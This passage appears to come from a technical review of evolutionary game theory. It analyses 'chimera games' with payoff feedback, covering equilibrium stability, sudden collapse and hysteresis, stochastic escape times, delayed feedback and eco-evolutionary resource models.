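The outcome also depends on when the authority freezes the payoffs. If it does so while cooperation is growing, at a share of 0.35, the threshold of the game in force is 0.24, so cooperation keeps growing until it takes over completely instead of stopping at 0.56. If it acts at 0.60, while cooperation is declining towards the 0.56 mixture, the threshold is 0.66 and cooperation dies out. In this example, a freeze at any share other than an equilibrium makes the population continue in its current direction until only one strategy is left.

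In the swapped-payoff model of Chen and colleagues, the frozen game at a share of one half is neutral because both strategies earn the same against any partner. If the payoffs were frozen at these values, the share would stay wherever a disturbance left it. The stability of the equilibrium at one half therefore depends entirely on feedback, and the equilibrium is stable when R + S < T + P.

### The same mismatch in reverse

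In the reversed example, with the Snowdrift base game G(0.9, −0.1) and the Harmony target G(−1, −1), both parts of the slope change sign.

| Target | Equilibrium | Equilibrium game | Frozen part | Feedback part | Prediction from frozen game | Actual stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.113 | Stag Hunt | 0.99 | −0.23 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.562 | Stag Hunt | 0.68 | −1.64 | Unstable | Stable |
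| Harmony | 0.113 | Snowdrift | −0.99 | 0.23 | Stable | Stable |
| Harmony | 0.562 | Snowdrift | −0.68 | 1.64 | Stable | Unstable |

Quetti and colleagues present both cases as examples of chimera behaviour. But their revised supplement defines a chimera game as one in which feedback makes an otherwise unstable equilibrium stable, and only the case with the Prisoner's Dilemma target fits that definition. With the Harmony target, the population has 11.3% cooperators at equilibrium and plays a Snowdrift game, for which a stable mixture is the textbook result.

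The Snowdrift game is misleading about the rest of the range because it does not predict the threshold at 56.2%. That equilibrium would be stable if its payoffs were fixed, but feedback makes it a threshold.

Freezing the payoffs could therefore help a population with 55% cooperators, which would otherwise fall to 11.3%. If an authority fixed the payoffs at their threshold values, the share of cooperators would rise to 56.2% and stay there. But the same measure would keep a population with 60% cooperators from reaching full cooperation, as it otherwise would.

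### Whether standard theory fails

Quetti and colleagues wrote in their first version that their results have "no classical game theory analogue". This is true only if classical theory means games with fixed payoff matrices. Evolutionary game theorists also study population games. *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) defines these by a continuous function that gives each strategy's payoff for every possible composition of the population. The function is linear in the special case where players are matched at random to play a game with a fixed payoff matrix. Sandholm considers focusing on the linear case "unnecessarily restrictive" for modeling large populations.

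Road traffic is a standard example. A commuter's travel time depends on how many others take the same road. It typically stays almost constant until the road becomes congested and then increases quickly, which is a superlinear response. If two roads take equally long and some drivers switch from one to the other, the road they join slows down and the one they leave speeds up, so drivers have a reason to switch back. If travel times were fixed at their equilibrium values, drivers would be indifferent between the roads and any division of the traffic could persist, but the stable division is not considered irrational for that reason.

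The standard test for an evolutionarily stable state already allows for such responses. With two strategies, it requires

(ρ − ρ*)Δπ(ρ) < 0

for every other share ρ close to the equilibrium ρ*. In words, cooperators must earn less than defectors when there are slightly too many of them and more when there are slightly too few. The payoffs in this test are those at the disturbed share ρ. Someone who reasons from the equilibrium game combines two different states, taking the mix of partners from the disturbed population and the payoff matrix from the undisturbed one.

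The mixture at 0.562 passes the proper test, since Δπ is 0.011 at a share of 0.55 and −0.008 at 0.57. It also passes a stricter version, which requires Δπ to slope downward at the equilibrium. According to Sandholm, states that pass the stricter version are stable under a wide range of rules for changing strategy, including typical forms of imitation and direct comparison of strategies' payoffs. The mixture's stability therefore doesn't depend on using the replicator equation.

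Standard theory for multiplayer games also predicts this stable mixture in the equivalent four-player game with fixed payoffs. In their revised version, Quetti and colleagues limit the claim of novelty to "game-theoretic frameworks with fixed payoff structures", which is still too broad unless it refers only to two-player games.

### More than one matrix for the same population

There is a further difficulty with the idea that a population's equilibrium game contradicts its behaviour. The behaviour does not determine the equilibrium game. Bruegger shows that, with two strategies, the matrix affects the replicator equation only through one combination of its entries, which in the present notation is Δπ. Take any number h, add ρh to D_r and subtract (1 − ρ)h from D_g. Then

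−(1 − ρ)(D_r + ρh) − ρ(D_g − (1 − ρ)h) = −(1 − ρ)D_r − ρD_g

because the two terms in h cancel. The payoff advantage is the same at every share, and so is the path of the population from any starting point.

With h = −0.8, the equilibrium game of the main example changes from G(−0.30, 0.38) to about G(0.05, −0.07), a Snowdrift game. The frozen part of the slope becomes −0.12 and the feedback part −0.84, so the total is still −0.96. The mixture now appears to have the location and stability expected in a Snowdrift game.

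This change corresponds to an insurance scheme among cooperators. When two cooperators meet, each pays a premium of 0.8(1 − ρ) into a fund, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator receives 0.8ρ from it. At the stable mixture, the premium is 0.35 and the compensation is 0.45. Cooperators meet other cooperators with probability ρ and defectors with probability 1 − ρ, so the fund balances at every share of cooperators, and the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors don't change. But a cooperator now loses less when exploited and gains less from mutual cooperation, which is enough to turn the Stag Hunt into a Snowdrift game.

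Freezing the payoffs of the insured population has a different effect, because the authority then also fixes the premium at 0.35 and the compensation at 0.45. If the share of cooperators drops to 0.55, fewer cooperators pay premiums and more claim compensation. The fund then runs a deficit of about 0.010 per cooperator, which an outside subsidy has to cover. Without the scheme, cooperators would earn 0.008 less than defectors after a freeze. The subsidy more than makes up for this, so the share of cooperators recovers. The effect of freezing payoffs therefore depends on which payments are frozen.

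Other values of h give other equilibrium games, and any h below −0.68 gives a Snowdrift game. At h = −1.64 the feedback part vanishes at the mixture, and the equilibrium game, now G(0.42, −0.54), correctly predicts both the direction and the strength of the population's return. Quetti and colleagues came close to this point in their first version, where they noted that a chimera game has the same mixture as a whole line of ordinary Snowdrift games. But those fixed games match the chimera game only in the location of the equilibrium, while the transformation with h preserves Δπ at every share.

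Under linear feedback, the alternative matrix can stay within the model of Quetti and colleagues. Their chimera example blends G(−0.9, −0.7) with G(1, 1). Setting h = −0.2 gives a blend of G(−0.7, −0.7) with G(1, 0.8), and both populations approach 0.441 at the same speed and settle there. The equilibrium game is G(−0.06, 0.05) in the first version and G(0.05, −0.04) in the second, so only the first is a chimera game. Researchers could never tell from records of the share over time which version a population was playing.

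For other exponents, the form of the model removes the ambiguity. With f = ρ², Δπ is a cubic whose four coefficients determine the four base and target strengths, and the insured version is not a blend of two fixed games with weight ρ². A researcher who knew that the payoffs followed this form exactly could therefore recover the Stag Hunt from Δπ alone. But the researcher could not learn the form from the dynamics, because the insured version fits them equally well.

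### What remains of the chimera idea

Whether a payoff matrix describes anything real depends on what its entries stand for. *Two conceptions of evolutionary games*, an essay prompted by the use of game theory in experiments on tumours and microbes, distinguishes reductive games, in which fitness is a property of individuals, from effective games, in which it is a summary statistic for a subpopulation. If the entries are payoffs that individuals receive in actual meetings, an observer could tell the insured population from the uninsured one by following the payments, and it is a factual claim that the population plays a Stag Hunt. If researchers know only the growth rates of two cell types in mixtures of different composition, they know Δπ but cannot tell one matrix from the other. Calling such a system a chimera game would describe only the researchers' choice of matrix.

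The chimera idea is useful as a warning against inferring stability from payoffs measured at one state. Quetti and colleagues raise this concern when they question whether policymakers can steer a social system using only local observations of its current state. The idea does not reveal a new kind of stability or a failure of evolutionary game theory.

Their model lends some support to the concern, because the mistake would lead to the wrong policy in both cases above. An official who found 56% cooperation and a Stag Hunt might pay for a short campaign to raise the share to 60%, expecting cooperation to spread on its own from there. Cooperation would instead fall back to 56% once the campaign ended. An official who found 11% cooperation and a Snowdrift game might conclude that no temporary campaign could have a lasting effect, although one that raised the share above 56.2% would lead to full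 cooperation.

Random fluctuations in payoffs, like feedback, can make a payoff matrix misleading. In one example from *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025), defection would take over if players always received the average payoffs, but with the fluctuations cooperators and defectors coexist, as in a Snowdrift game. Noise can also give a coordination game, the class that includes the Stag Hunt, one or even two stable mixtures.

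A better method is to measure what cooperators and defectors earn at several shares of cooperators, which requires no payoff matrix. In the main example, cooperators earn 0.05 more than defectors when half the population cooperates and 0.04 less when 60% does. These two measurements show that a stable mixture lies between those shares, provided that Δπ crosses zero only once there. The timing of the measurements matters if payoffs respond slowly. A researcher who moved the share from 56.2% to 60% and measured at once would still find the old payoffs, with cooperators 0.026 ahead, and would mistake the stable mixture for a threshold.

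## Sudden collapse, random fluctuations and delayed feedback

In the worked example with squared feedback, the base game's D_r is 0.1, so while cooperation is rare, a cooperator who meets a defector earns 0.1 less than a defector would. Suppose this loss slowly grows, perhaps because defectors find better ways to exploit others, and the rest of the model stays the same. Quetti and colleagues do not study gradual changes of this kind, but their formula for the payoff advantage covers any value of D_r. With D standing for the base game's D_r, it becomes

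Δπ = −D + (0.9 + D)ρ − (1 − D)ρ² − (0.9 + D)ρ³

Setting Δπ to zero and solving for D gives the value of D at which a share ρ would be an equilibrium:

D = [0.9ρ − ρ²/(1 − ρ²)] / (1 − ρ)

This value rises from 0 at a share of zero to a maximum of about 0.283 at a share of 0.41, then falls back to 0 at a share of 0.588. Any D between 0 and 0.283 therefore has two equilibria, one on each side of 0.41. They merge when D reaches the maximum and disappear above it, in a fold bifurcation.

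| Base game's D_r | Unstable threshold | Stable mixture | Time for a small deviation from the mixture to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 2.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 7.1 |
| 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 25 |
| 0.29 | none | none | – |

As D_r rises from 0 to 0.28, cooperation declines only from 59% to 43%, but at 0.29 full defection is the only stable state. *The evolution of n-player cooperation* (Bach, Helvik and Christiansen, 2006) describes a similar "catastrophic event" in a three-player game with a contribution threshold, at the edge of the region where cooperators and defectors can coexist.

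With D_r at 0.29, cooperation collapses slowly at first because defectors earn only 0.0035 more than cooperators when the share of cooperators is 41%. In the replicator equation, that share takes about 114 units of time to fall from 50% to 30%, and then only about 26 to fall from 30% to 1%.

### A collapse that is hard to reverse

Suppose D_r returns to 0.1 once only 1% of the population cooperates. The same payoffs supported 56% cooperators before the collapse, but 1% is below the threshold of 11.3%, so cooperation keeps shrinking. The threshold drops below 1% only when D_r is below about 0.009, and it disappears when D_r reaches 0. Once D_r is negative, the base game is a Harmony game, and even a few surviving cooperators will spread until they make up about 59% of the population. When D_r is between 0 and 0.283, its value alone does not determine whether most people cooperate or nobody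 does. The outcome also depends on past conditions, which is known as hysteresis.

A temporary rise in D_r does no lasting damage if it ends before the share falls below the threshold. Starting from the mixture at 56%, the population can withstand a jump in D_r from 0.1 to 0.29 for about 137 units of time, but a jump to 0.4 for only about 24.

With the same two games and linear feedback, cooperation declines gradually as D_r rises. The stable mixture has 21% cooperators when D_r is −0.1, 6% when it is −0.01 and none when it reaches 0. Lowering D_r again brings cooperators back along the same path. Squared feedback sustains far more cooperation (61% when D_r is −0.1) and does so up to a much higher D_r, but cooperation then collapses suddenly and is difficult to restore.

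In group games too, cooperation can either fade gradually or collapse suddenly. Villegas and Meloni vary the sucker's payoff (−D_r in their model) in a population that plays both two-player and three-player games. With their standard payoffs, cooperation fades gradually if fewer than one game in eleven has three players. Above that fraction, it drops suddenly from a positive share to zero, and full defection and a mix of cooperators and defectors are both stable over a range of payoffs.

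### Slower recovery near the fold

As the threshold and the mixture approach each other, the slope of Δπ at both shrinks to zero, so the population returns to the mixture more slowly after a small shock. The halving time in the table therefore grows steeply as D_r nears 0.283. Close to the fold, the recovery time is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance between D_r and its value at the fold, so cutting this distance to a quarter doubles the time.

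Slower recovery could therefore warn of a collapse when the level of cooperation gives little sign of one. But it does not show that the loss will be sudden, because recovery also slows under linear feedback, where cooperation declines without a jump. In that case, the halving time grows from 6.5 to 57 units as D_r rises from −0.1 to −0.01.

A large shock can also cause a collapse well before the fold. At a D_r of 0.1, the share must fall by 45 percentage points to reach the threshold, but at 0.28 a fall of about 5 points is enough.

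### Chance near the threshold

In a finite population, chance can move the share ρ across the threshold in either direction. Villegas and Meloni analyse players who imitate one another by the same rule as in the simulations of Quetti and colleagues, where the strength of selection, w, sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. In N updates, or one per individual on average, random copying adds a variance of about ρ(1 − ρ)/N to the share, whatever the payoffs are. These N updates make up one unit of time.

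Let ρ₀ be the starting share, ρ₋ the threshold and s the slope of Δπ there. With weak selection, their formula for the probability of reaching the stable mixture simplifies to

½[1 + erf((ρ₀ − ρ₋)√(wNs/2))]

The error function, erf, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the probability is one half at the threshold and approaches 0 on one side and 1 on the other. The range of starting shares with an uncertain outcome narrows as 1/√N. Villegas and Meloni confirm this in simulations with 500 to 50,000 players for both the game with groups of three and their pairwise model with memory.

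In the example with squared feedback, s is about 0.76. With 1,000 individuals and w = 1, the probability of reaching the mixture rises from 10% to 90% as the starting share of cooperators increases from about 7% to 16%. With 100,000 individuals, the same rise occurs between 10.8% and 11.8%. A campaign that raised cooperation from zero to 12% would therefore succeed about half the time in the smaller population, although it always succeeds in the replicator equation.

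### How long coexistence lasts

A finite population without mutation cannot stay at the mixture forever. Each update has some chance of moving the share of cooperators away from the mixture, and a long run of such updates will eventually occur. If the run takes the share below the threshold, defectors earn more than cooperators and usually take over. Once no cooperators remain, nobody can copy cooperation, so it cannot return. *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* (2016) describes states like this mixture as metastable, meaning that the population reaches them quickly and then stays for a very long time.

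The expected wait follows from the imitation rule. In one update, the number of cooperators rises by one with probability ρ(1 − ρ)/(1 + exp(−wΔπ)) and falls by one with probability ρ(1 − ρ)/(1 + exp(wΔπ)). The ratio of the first probability to the second is exp(wΔπ).

While the population is near the mixture, it moves from n to n + 1 cooperators about as often as it moves back. It therefore spends less time with n cooperators than with n + 1, by a factor of roughly exp(−wΔπ). Between the threshold and the mixture, Δπ is positive, so each step down makes the state rarer. Multiplying the factors for all the steps adds up the values of Δπ in the exponent. In a large population, this sum is close to N times the area under Δπ, and the time to escape to defection grows roughly as

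exp(wN ∫ Δπ dρ)

with the integral running from the threshold to the mixture.

*Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (Assaf and Mobilia, 2010) derives the same kind of integral for fixed two-player games, and its results agree closely with numerical solutions for populations of 100 to 300. A Snowdrift game has no threshold, so chance must remove the last cooperator or defector, and the integral runs to 0 or 1. With the drivers' payoffs from the first example of Snowdrift, the integral is 2/3 toward full defection and 1/6 toward full cooperation, so defectors are much more likely to die out first.

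With squared feedback and a D_r of 0.1, the integral from the threshold to the mixture is about 0.029. For w = 1, the exponent is about 3 with 100 individuals and 29 with 1,000. The usual approximation for escape over a barrier multiplies the exponential by about 60, so coexistence would last about 1,000 updates per individual in the smaller population and 2 × 10¹⁴ in the larger one. The estimate for the smaller population is rough, because the approximation assumes a large exponent. Chance could also eliminate the defectors, but the integral in that direction is about 0.17, six times as large, so a collapse into defection is far more likely.

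Selection strength matters as much as population size because the exponent depends on them only through their product. A population of 1,000 with w = 0.1 has the same exponent as one of 100 with w = 1. In the simulations by Quetti and colleagues, each agent adds up its payoffs from four games, so w is effectively about 4, and with 2,500 agents the exponent would be about 290. A simulation of the squared example with these settings would practically never show the collapse.

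The barrier shrinks quickly near the fold. For 1,000 individuals and w = 1, the exponent falls from 29 to 8 as D_r rises to 0.2, then to 1.9 at 0.25 and 0.05 at 0.28. This population would probably lose cooperation well before D_r reached 0.283, unless D_r rose very fast.

### What mutation changes

After a collapse, cooperation can return if players occasionally switch strategy at random. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add this random switching, or mutation, to the kind of public goods game that Hauert and McAvoy study, but let the multiplication factor r depend in any way on the number of contributors. When mutation is rare enough, each mutant strategy dies out or takes over before the next mutation, so the population is almost always all cooperators or all defectors.

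Under weak selection, the proportion of time that a population of N spends in full cooperation is

½ + (wc/4)[r(n)(N − n)/n + 1 − N]

where c is a cooperator's contribution, n is the group size and r(n) is the factor when everybody in the group contributes. Cooperation prevails more than half the time if r(n) exceeds n(N − 1)/(N − n), which is 5.21 for groups of five in a population of 100. With w = 0.01 and c = 1, a factor of 7 gives 58.5% and a factor of 3 gives 39.5%.

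The factors for groups with fewer contributors don't affect these figures. Comparing the two uniform states under weak selection means summing the payoff advantage over every possible composition of the population. In a large population, this amounts to summing the gains from being the first contributor, the second and so on. The total is the return from a full group minus the total cost, regardless of how the return grows with each added contributor. Wang and colleagues check this with simulations in which 0.1% of updates are mutations. The formula holds even in a case where the return is very low unless all five members contribute.

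The population in this model switches between nearly everybody cooperating and nearly everybody defecting. Cooperators make up 58.5% of the population on average, and a researcher who saw only this long-run average could mistake the switching for coexistence.

The rare-mutation result does not apply to a population with a long-lived mixture. With squared feedback, 1,000 individuals and w = 1, the population would leave the mixture before the next mutation only if mutations were rarer than about one in 10¹⁷ updates. The rare-mutation theory would predict almost permanent defection in this case, because the area under Δπ from 0 to 1 is −0.15.

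More realistic mutation rates give the opposite outcome. In a population of 1,000 defectors, a single mutant cooperator has about one chance in 20,000 of starting a recovery that reaches the mixture. If 0.1% of updates are mutations, about one mutant appears per unit of time, so the population should recover within a few tens of thousands of units. The mixture then lasts around 10¹⁴ units, so the population would spend nearly all its time there, whereas without mutation it would end in permanent defection.

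### Payoffs that respond late

The payoffs have so far responded to cooperation immediately. Quetti and colleagues also let them depend on the share of cooperators a time τ earlier, as when an online platform changes its rules only after a monitoring period. The current share still determines whom a player meets:

dρ/dt = ρ(1 − ρ)Δπ(ρ(t), ρ(t − τ))

At an equilibrium, the share is the same now as it was a time τ ago, so the delay drops out and every equilibrium stays where it was. Its stability can change, however. If x is a small deviation from an equilibrium ρ*, then

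dx/dt = αx(t) + γx(t − τ)

Here α and γ are ρ*(1 − ρ*) times the frozen and feedback parts of the slope of Δπ, respectively. Without delay, both terms respond to the current deviation, and the equilibrium is stable if α + γ is negative. With delay, the feedback term responds to an earlier deviation, which may have changed sign since then.

Trying a solution of the form exp(zt) gives z = α + γ exp(−zτ). Growing oscillations first become possible when z is purely imaginary. Setting z = iω and separating the real and imaginary parts yields

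0 = α + γ cos(ωτ)

ω = −γ sin(ωτ)

Squaring and adding these gives ω² = γ² − α², so a delay can start oscillations only if γ is larger in size than α. For negative γ, the critical delay is

τ_c = arccos(−α/γ) / √(γ² − α²)

For the linear example with base game G(−0.9, −0.7) and target G(1, 1), α is about 0.028 and γ about −0.441, so the critical delay is about 3.43. In Quetti and colleagues' numerical solutions, the population returns to 44.1% cooperators for shorter delays and oscillates permanently for longer ones. The oscillations begin with a period of about 14 and grow as the delay increases. While cooperation is spreading, the payoffs still reflect an earlier time when there were fewer cooperators and cooperating was more advantageous, so the share of cooperators overshoots. The reverse happens when cooperation is declining.

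Stronger selection makes the same delay more disruptive. Quetti and colleagues find that, in a finite population, the critical delay is inversely proportional to the strength of selection and to the number of games each player plays per update. In their agent-based simulations, the population fluctuates around the mixture when the delay is shorter than the predicted critical value and keeps oscillating when it is longer.

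### Why every chimera state has a critical delay

In a chimera game, α is positive because the equilibrium game is a Stag Hunt, and α + γ is negative because the mixture is stable without delay. So γ must be negative and larger in magnitude than α, which is the condition for oscillations. A long enough delay therefore destabilises every chimera state. Quetti and colleagues derive the condition for linear feedback, but it also holds for a curved map, because the map's slope changes only the value of γ. With squared feedback, α is about 0.168 and γ about −0.405 at the 56.2% mixture. This gives a critical delay of about 3.1, where oscillations start with a period of about 17.

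Other stable mixtures may stay stable under any delay. When the base game is the Snowdrift game G(0.9, −0.1) and the target is Harmony, the mixture at 11.3% has α = −0.099 and γ = 0.023. The immediate response is stronger than the delayed one, so no delay can make this mixture unstable.

A delay can also help identify a population's payoff matrix. The insurance scheme among cooperators leaves the population's path unchanged only if all payments respond immediately. If premiums and compensation also depend on the past share, the critical delay is about 8.3 with insurance, compared with 3.1 without it. At a delay of 5, small disturbances would therefore die out in the insured population but grow in the uninsured one.

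These results depend on what is delayed. *Small time delay approximation in replicator dynamics* (2023) describes an earlier model that has separate equations for a strategy's share and the population's size. In that model, oscillations are impossible and the mixture is stable for any delay. Delays that differ between strategies can also move or create equilibria. *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays* (2021) gives an example with the fixed Snowdrift payoffs R = 2, S = 0.5, T = 2.95 and P = 0. Without delay, the only mixed equilibrium has 34.5% cooperators. If the cooperators' delay exceeds about 1.1 and the defectors' delay is twice as long, a threshold also appears, above which the population moves to full cooperation. For a Stag Hunt with a threshold at 60%, *Compartment model of strategy-dependent time delays in replicator dynamics* (2024) reports that a long enough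 delay for cooperators removes the threshold and leaves only full defection stable.

### Whether oscillations can end cooperation

A delay could turn coexistence into full defection if the swings around a mixture grew large enough to cross the threshold below it. None of the published studies cited here shows this in a social dilemma. The delayed examples of Quetti and colleagues use linear feedback and have no threshold. Villegas and Meloni do not follow their population beyond the point where slow memory destabilises its upper mixture.

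The closest published results concern replicating systems with a stable coexistence state and a stable extinct state. *Lag-Induced Critical Transitions to Extinction in Replicating Systems* (2026) finds that a longer replication lag enlarges the set of starting points that lead to extinction, especially near the fold. *Polymerase-mediated quasispecies dynamics* (2026) finds the same kind of change while the equilibria do not move. Both studies show that a delay can redirect a population towards extinction, but neither involves oscillations between cooperation and defection.

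With squared feedback, D_r is at least 0.1 and D_g is at least −0.9 for any past share of cooperators, so Δπ cannot exceed ρ − 0.1. A population that falls below 10% cooperators therefore cannot recover, whatever its history. Between 10% and the threshold at 11.3%, the outcome depends on how earlier shares have yet to affect payoffs.

A very long delay can make cooperation fall below 10% after a single rise. If the delay is 20 and the share of cooperators has been 50% up to time 0, the payoffs reflect that 50% share for the first 20 units of time. They favour cooperators, whose share climbs to about 99%. The payoffs then begin to reflect this rise and become those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation falls below 10% soon after time 40 and never recovers. In a population of 1,000, fewer than one defector would remain at the peak, so chance might establish full cooperation before this collapse.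 For delays only slightly longer than 3.1, it is unknown whether the population settles into oscillations above the threshold or collapses.

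## Incentives that change at their own speed

When fishers catch less, the stock takes years to recover, and the reward for overfishing grows only as the fish return. An incentive of this kind moves gradually, so neither an instant response nor a fixed delay describes it well. Models of such cases replace the feedback map with a second variable, the state of the environment n. It runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (replete) and serves as the weight of the target game:

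Δπ = (1 − n)Δπ1 + nΔπ2

The share of cooperators now pushes n up or down but no longer determines it, so the same share can occur with a rich or a poor environment. Quetti and colleagues designed their model as an alternative to these "eco-evolutionary" or "feedback-evolving" games, for settings without a separate resource, such as social norms. The two kinds of model are closely related, and comparing them shows how fast incentives must respond for a chimera state to survive.

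### A resource that cooperators restore

Joshua Weitz and co-authors introduced the best-known version in 2016. Wang and Fu (2020), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, review it and the work that followed. Cooperators restore the resource, and defectors degrade it:

dn/dt = εn(1 − n)[θρ − (1 − ρ)]

Here θ is the ratio of the rate at which cooperators restore the resource to the rate at which defectors degrade it, and ε sets the speed of both. The factor n(1 − n) keeps n between 0 and 1.

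At intermediate levels, the resource stops changing only when the share of cooperators is 1/(1 + θ), so every interior equilibrium has this share, whatever the payoffs. The payoffs determine only how much of the resource is left at equilibrium.

Weitz and co-authors mainly studied a Harmony game in the depleted environment and a Prisoner's Dilemma in the replete one. Cooperators spread while the resource is scarce and restore it. Defectors then do better, spread and deplete it again. These swings grow if

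D_r2/D_g2 > D_r1/D_g1

and die out if the inequality is reversed. With these two classes of game, the inequality holds exactly when the equilibrium game is a Stag Hunt. The growing swings take the population closer and closer to full cooperation and full defection in turn, which Weitz and co-authors call an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

Two examples from Ito and Yamamichi (2024), *A complete classification of evolutionary games with environmental feedback*, show that changing one payoff can change the outcome. In both, θ = 2, the replete game is G(3, 1), and the equilibrium share is one third. When the depleted game is G(−1.5, −0.25), the game at equilibrium is about G(−0.21, 0.11), a Stag Hunt, and the swings grow. Lowering the payoff for mutual defection in the depleted environment from 0.75 to 0.05 changes the depleted game to G(−1.5, −0.95). The game at equilibrium is then about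 G(0.32, −0.16), a Snowdrift game, and the population settles at the equilibrium.

The speed ε does not affect these results. Near the equilibrium, the resource's rate of change depends on the share of cooperators but not on the resource itself, so the resource does not damp its own movements. Whether swings grow or shrink then depends only on the slope of Δπ in the frozen game, so a chimera state is never stable in this environment. For example, the games G(−0.9, −0.7) and G(1, 1) with θ ≈ 1.27 have the same equilibrium as under instant linear feedback, with 44.1% cooperators. This equilibrium is stable under instant feedback but unstable with this resource at every speed.

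### A resource that settles down

Fish stocks regrow and pollutants decay, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, add such processes to the model. In their pollution example, each low emitter releases the pollutant at a rate e_L and each high emitter at a higher rate e_H. If the pollutant decays at a rate k, its level m follows

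dm/dt = −km + e_Lρ + e_H(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of low emitters. The level eventually lies between e_L/k, where it settles if everybody emits little, and e_H/k, where it settles if everybody emits a lot. Rescaling this range so that n = 1 is the cleanest state and n = 0 the dirtiest gives

dn/dt = k(ρ − n)

The environment, n, moves towards the current share of low emitters, ρ, and would stop there if the share stayed constant. A renewable resource that users harvest at different rates behaves similarly. At equilibrium n equals ρ, so the equilibria are the same as in the linear instant model, with at most two in the interior. One of these is always a saddle, which the population approaches from some directions and leaves in others, and it acts as a threshold.

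Tilman and colleagues describe the outcomes in terms of four incentives to change behaviour, which correspond to dilemma strengths.

| Incentive | Who gains by switching | Value |
|---|---|---|
| To lead a gold rush | The first defector, in a rich environment | D_g2 |
| To follow a gold rush | The last cooperator, in a rich environment | D_r2 |
| To lead an environmental movement | The first cooperator, in a poor environment | −D_r1 |
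| To follow an environmental movement | The last defector, in a poor environment | −D_g1 |

If neither incentive to lead is positive, full cooperation and full defection are both stable. If both incentives are positive, neither state is stable, and the population either reaches a mixture or keeps cycling. Tilman and colleagues find persistent cycles only when the two incentives to follow have a positive sum, their product exceeds the product of the two incentives to lead, and the environment responds more slowly than a critical speed.

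The first two conditions together mean that the game is a Stag Hunt at the non-saddle equilibrium. This follows because the values of D_r − D_g at the interior equilibria are the roots of a quadratic equation, and the quantities in the two conditions are the sum and product of those roots. The mixtures that can give way to cycles in this model are therefore exactly the chimera states.

### How fast incentives must respond

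The same approach works for any feedback map f if the environment moves towards f(ρ) instead of ρ:

dn/dt = (f(ρ) − n)/s

The adjustment time s is how long the environment takes to close about 63% of the gap between n and f(ρ) if the share stays constant. When s is close to zero, n nearly equals f(ρ), and the model reduces to that of Quetti and colleagues. Tilman and colleagues' pollutant is the case where f(ρ) = ρ and s = 1/k.

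Changing s leaves the equilibria where they are but can change their stability. Let x be a small deviation of the share from its equilibrium value, and y a small deviation of n. As in the analysis of delays, α and γ are ρ(1 − ρ) times the frozen and feedback parts of the slope of Δπ. Then

dx/dt = αx + (γ/f′)y

dy/dt = (f′x − y)/s

The standard test for two linear equations requires a negative trace and a positive determinant, which means that the equilibrium is stable when

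α + γ < 0 and α < 1/s

The first condition is the one for instant feedback. The second concerns only the frozen game and the adjustment time. If the frozen game is a Snowdrift game, α is negative and the second condition always holds, so a mixture that is stable under instant feedback stays stable however slowly the incentives adjust. In a chimera state, α is positive, and the mixture is stable only if

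s < 1/[ρ(1 − ρ)(D_r − D_g)]

In the example with squared feedback, α is about 0.168 at the 56.2% mixture, so the limit is about 5.9 units of time. In the linear example with 44.1% cooperators, the Stag Hunt at equilibrium is much weaker, and the limit is about 36 units. Unlike gradual adjustment, a fixed delay can also destabilise a Snowdrift mixture if the feedback is strong enough.

The outcome beyond the limit depends on the rest of the range. In the linear example, neither full cooperation nor full defection is stable, so the population cycles indefinitely. With squared feedback, full defection is stable. For s just above 5.9, calculating the next terms in the equations shows that small disturbances lead to small, permanent oscillations around the mixture.

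Larger disturbances can end cooperation. Suppose that 30% of the population cooperates at the start, with payoffs already adjusted to that share. Under instant feedback, the share of cooperators would rise smoothly to 56.2%. With s = 8, it climbs to about 85% before the payoffs catch up. After about 33 units of time, it falls below 10%, a level from which it can't recover.

### When the frozen game is a good guide

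The adjustment time also determines how long the frozen game predicts the population's movement. If the share in the squared example jumps from 56.2% to 60%, cooperators earn more than defectors under the old payoffs, so the frozen game predicts a further rise. If s is small, this advantage lasts for about half of s, or 0.05 units of time when s is 0.1. The share then starts to fall, so the frozen game fails to predict almost all of what happens. With s = 100, the old payoffs would last long enough for the share to move most of the way to full cooperation.

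The reversed example, with the Snowdrift base game G(0.9, −0.1) and the Harmony target, shows the opposite error. Its equilibrium at 56.2% is a threshold, and slower incentives cannot make it stable, because α + γ is positive at every s. But the frozen game is a Snowdrift game, which at first pulls the share back toward the equilibrium. With s = 100, a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth in the first 24 units of time, then grows and regains its original size only after about 180 units. Someone who watched for 20 units would probably conclude that the mixture was stable.

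A field study should therefore compare how fast payoffs adjust with how fast strategies change. If payoffs adjust much more slowly, measuring them once is enough to predict how the share of cooperators will move next, but not where it will settle. If payoffs adjust much faster, the measurements are out of date almost as soon as the share moves.

*Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) finds a similar minimum speed in a public goods game. An organiser raises or lowers the factor that multiplies cooperators' returns, depending on how much cooperators and defectors earn in total. Full defection is always stable in this model. A mixture of cooperators and defectors, with two thirds cooperators in the main example, is also stable, but only if the factor responds fast enough.

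To keep the mixture of cooperators and defectors stable, the factor must change at least 0.29 times as fast as strategies if each additional cooperator adds less to the group's benefit than the one before, 0.44 times as fast if each adds the same amount and 1.06 times as fast if each adds more. With constant returns, cooperators receive a larger factor than defectors, so if the factor stayed fixed, their payoff advantage would rise as they became more common, as in a Stag Hunt. The mixture stays stable only if the factor falls quickly enough to cancel this advantage, as in a chimera game.

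### Which pairs of games are bistable

Ito and Yamamichi use the resource equation of Weitz and co-authors but let the depleted and replete games belong to any of the four classes. They find bistability in many of the combinations and distinguish nine patterns, none of which has a Prisoner's Dilemma in the replete environment. Some combinations, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma when the resource is depleted and Harmony when it is replete, behave much like a single Stag Hunt. In others, full defection and a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors are both possible outcomes for the same payoffs.

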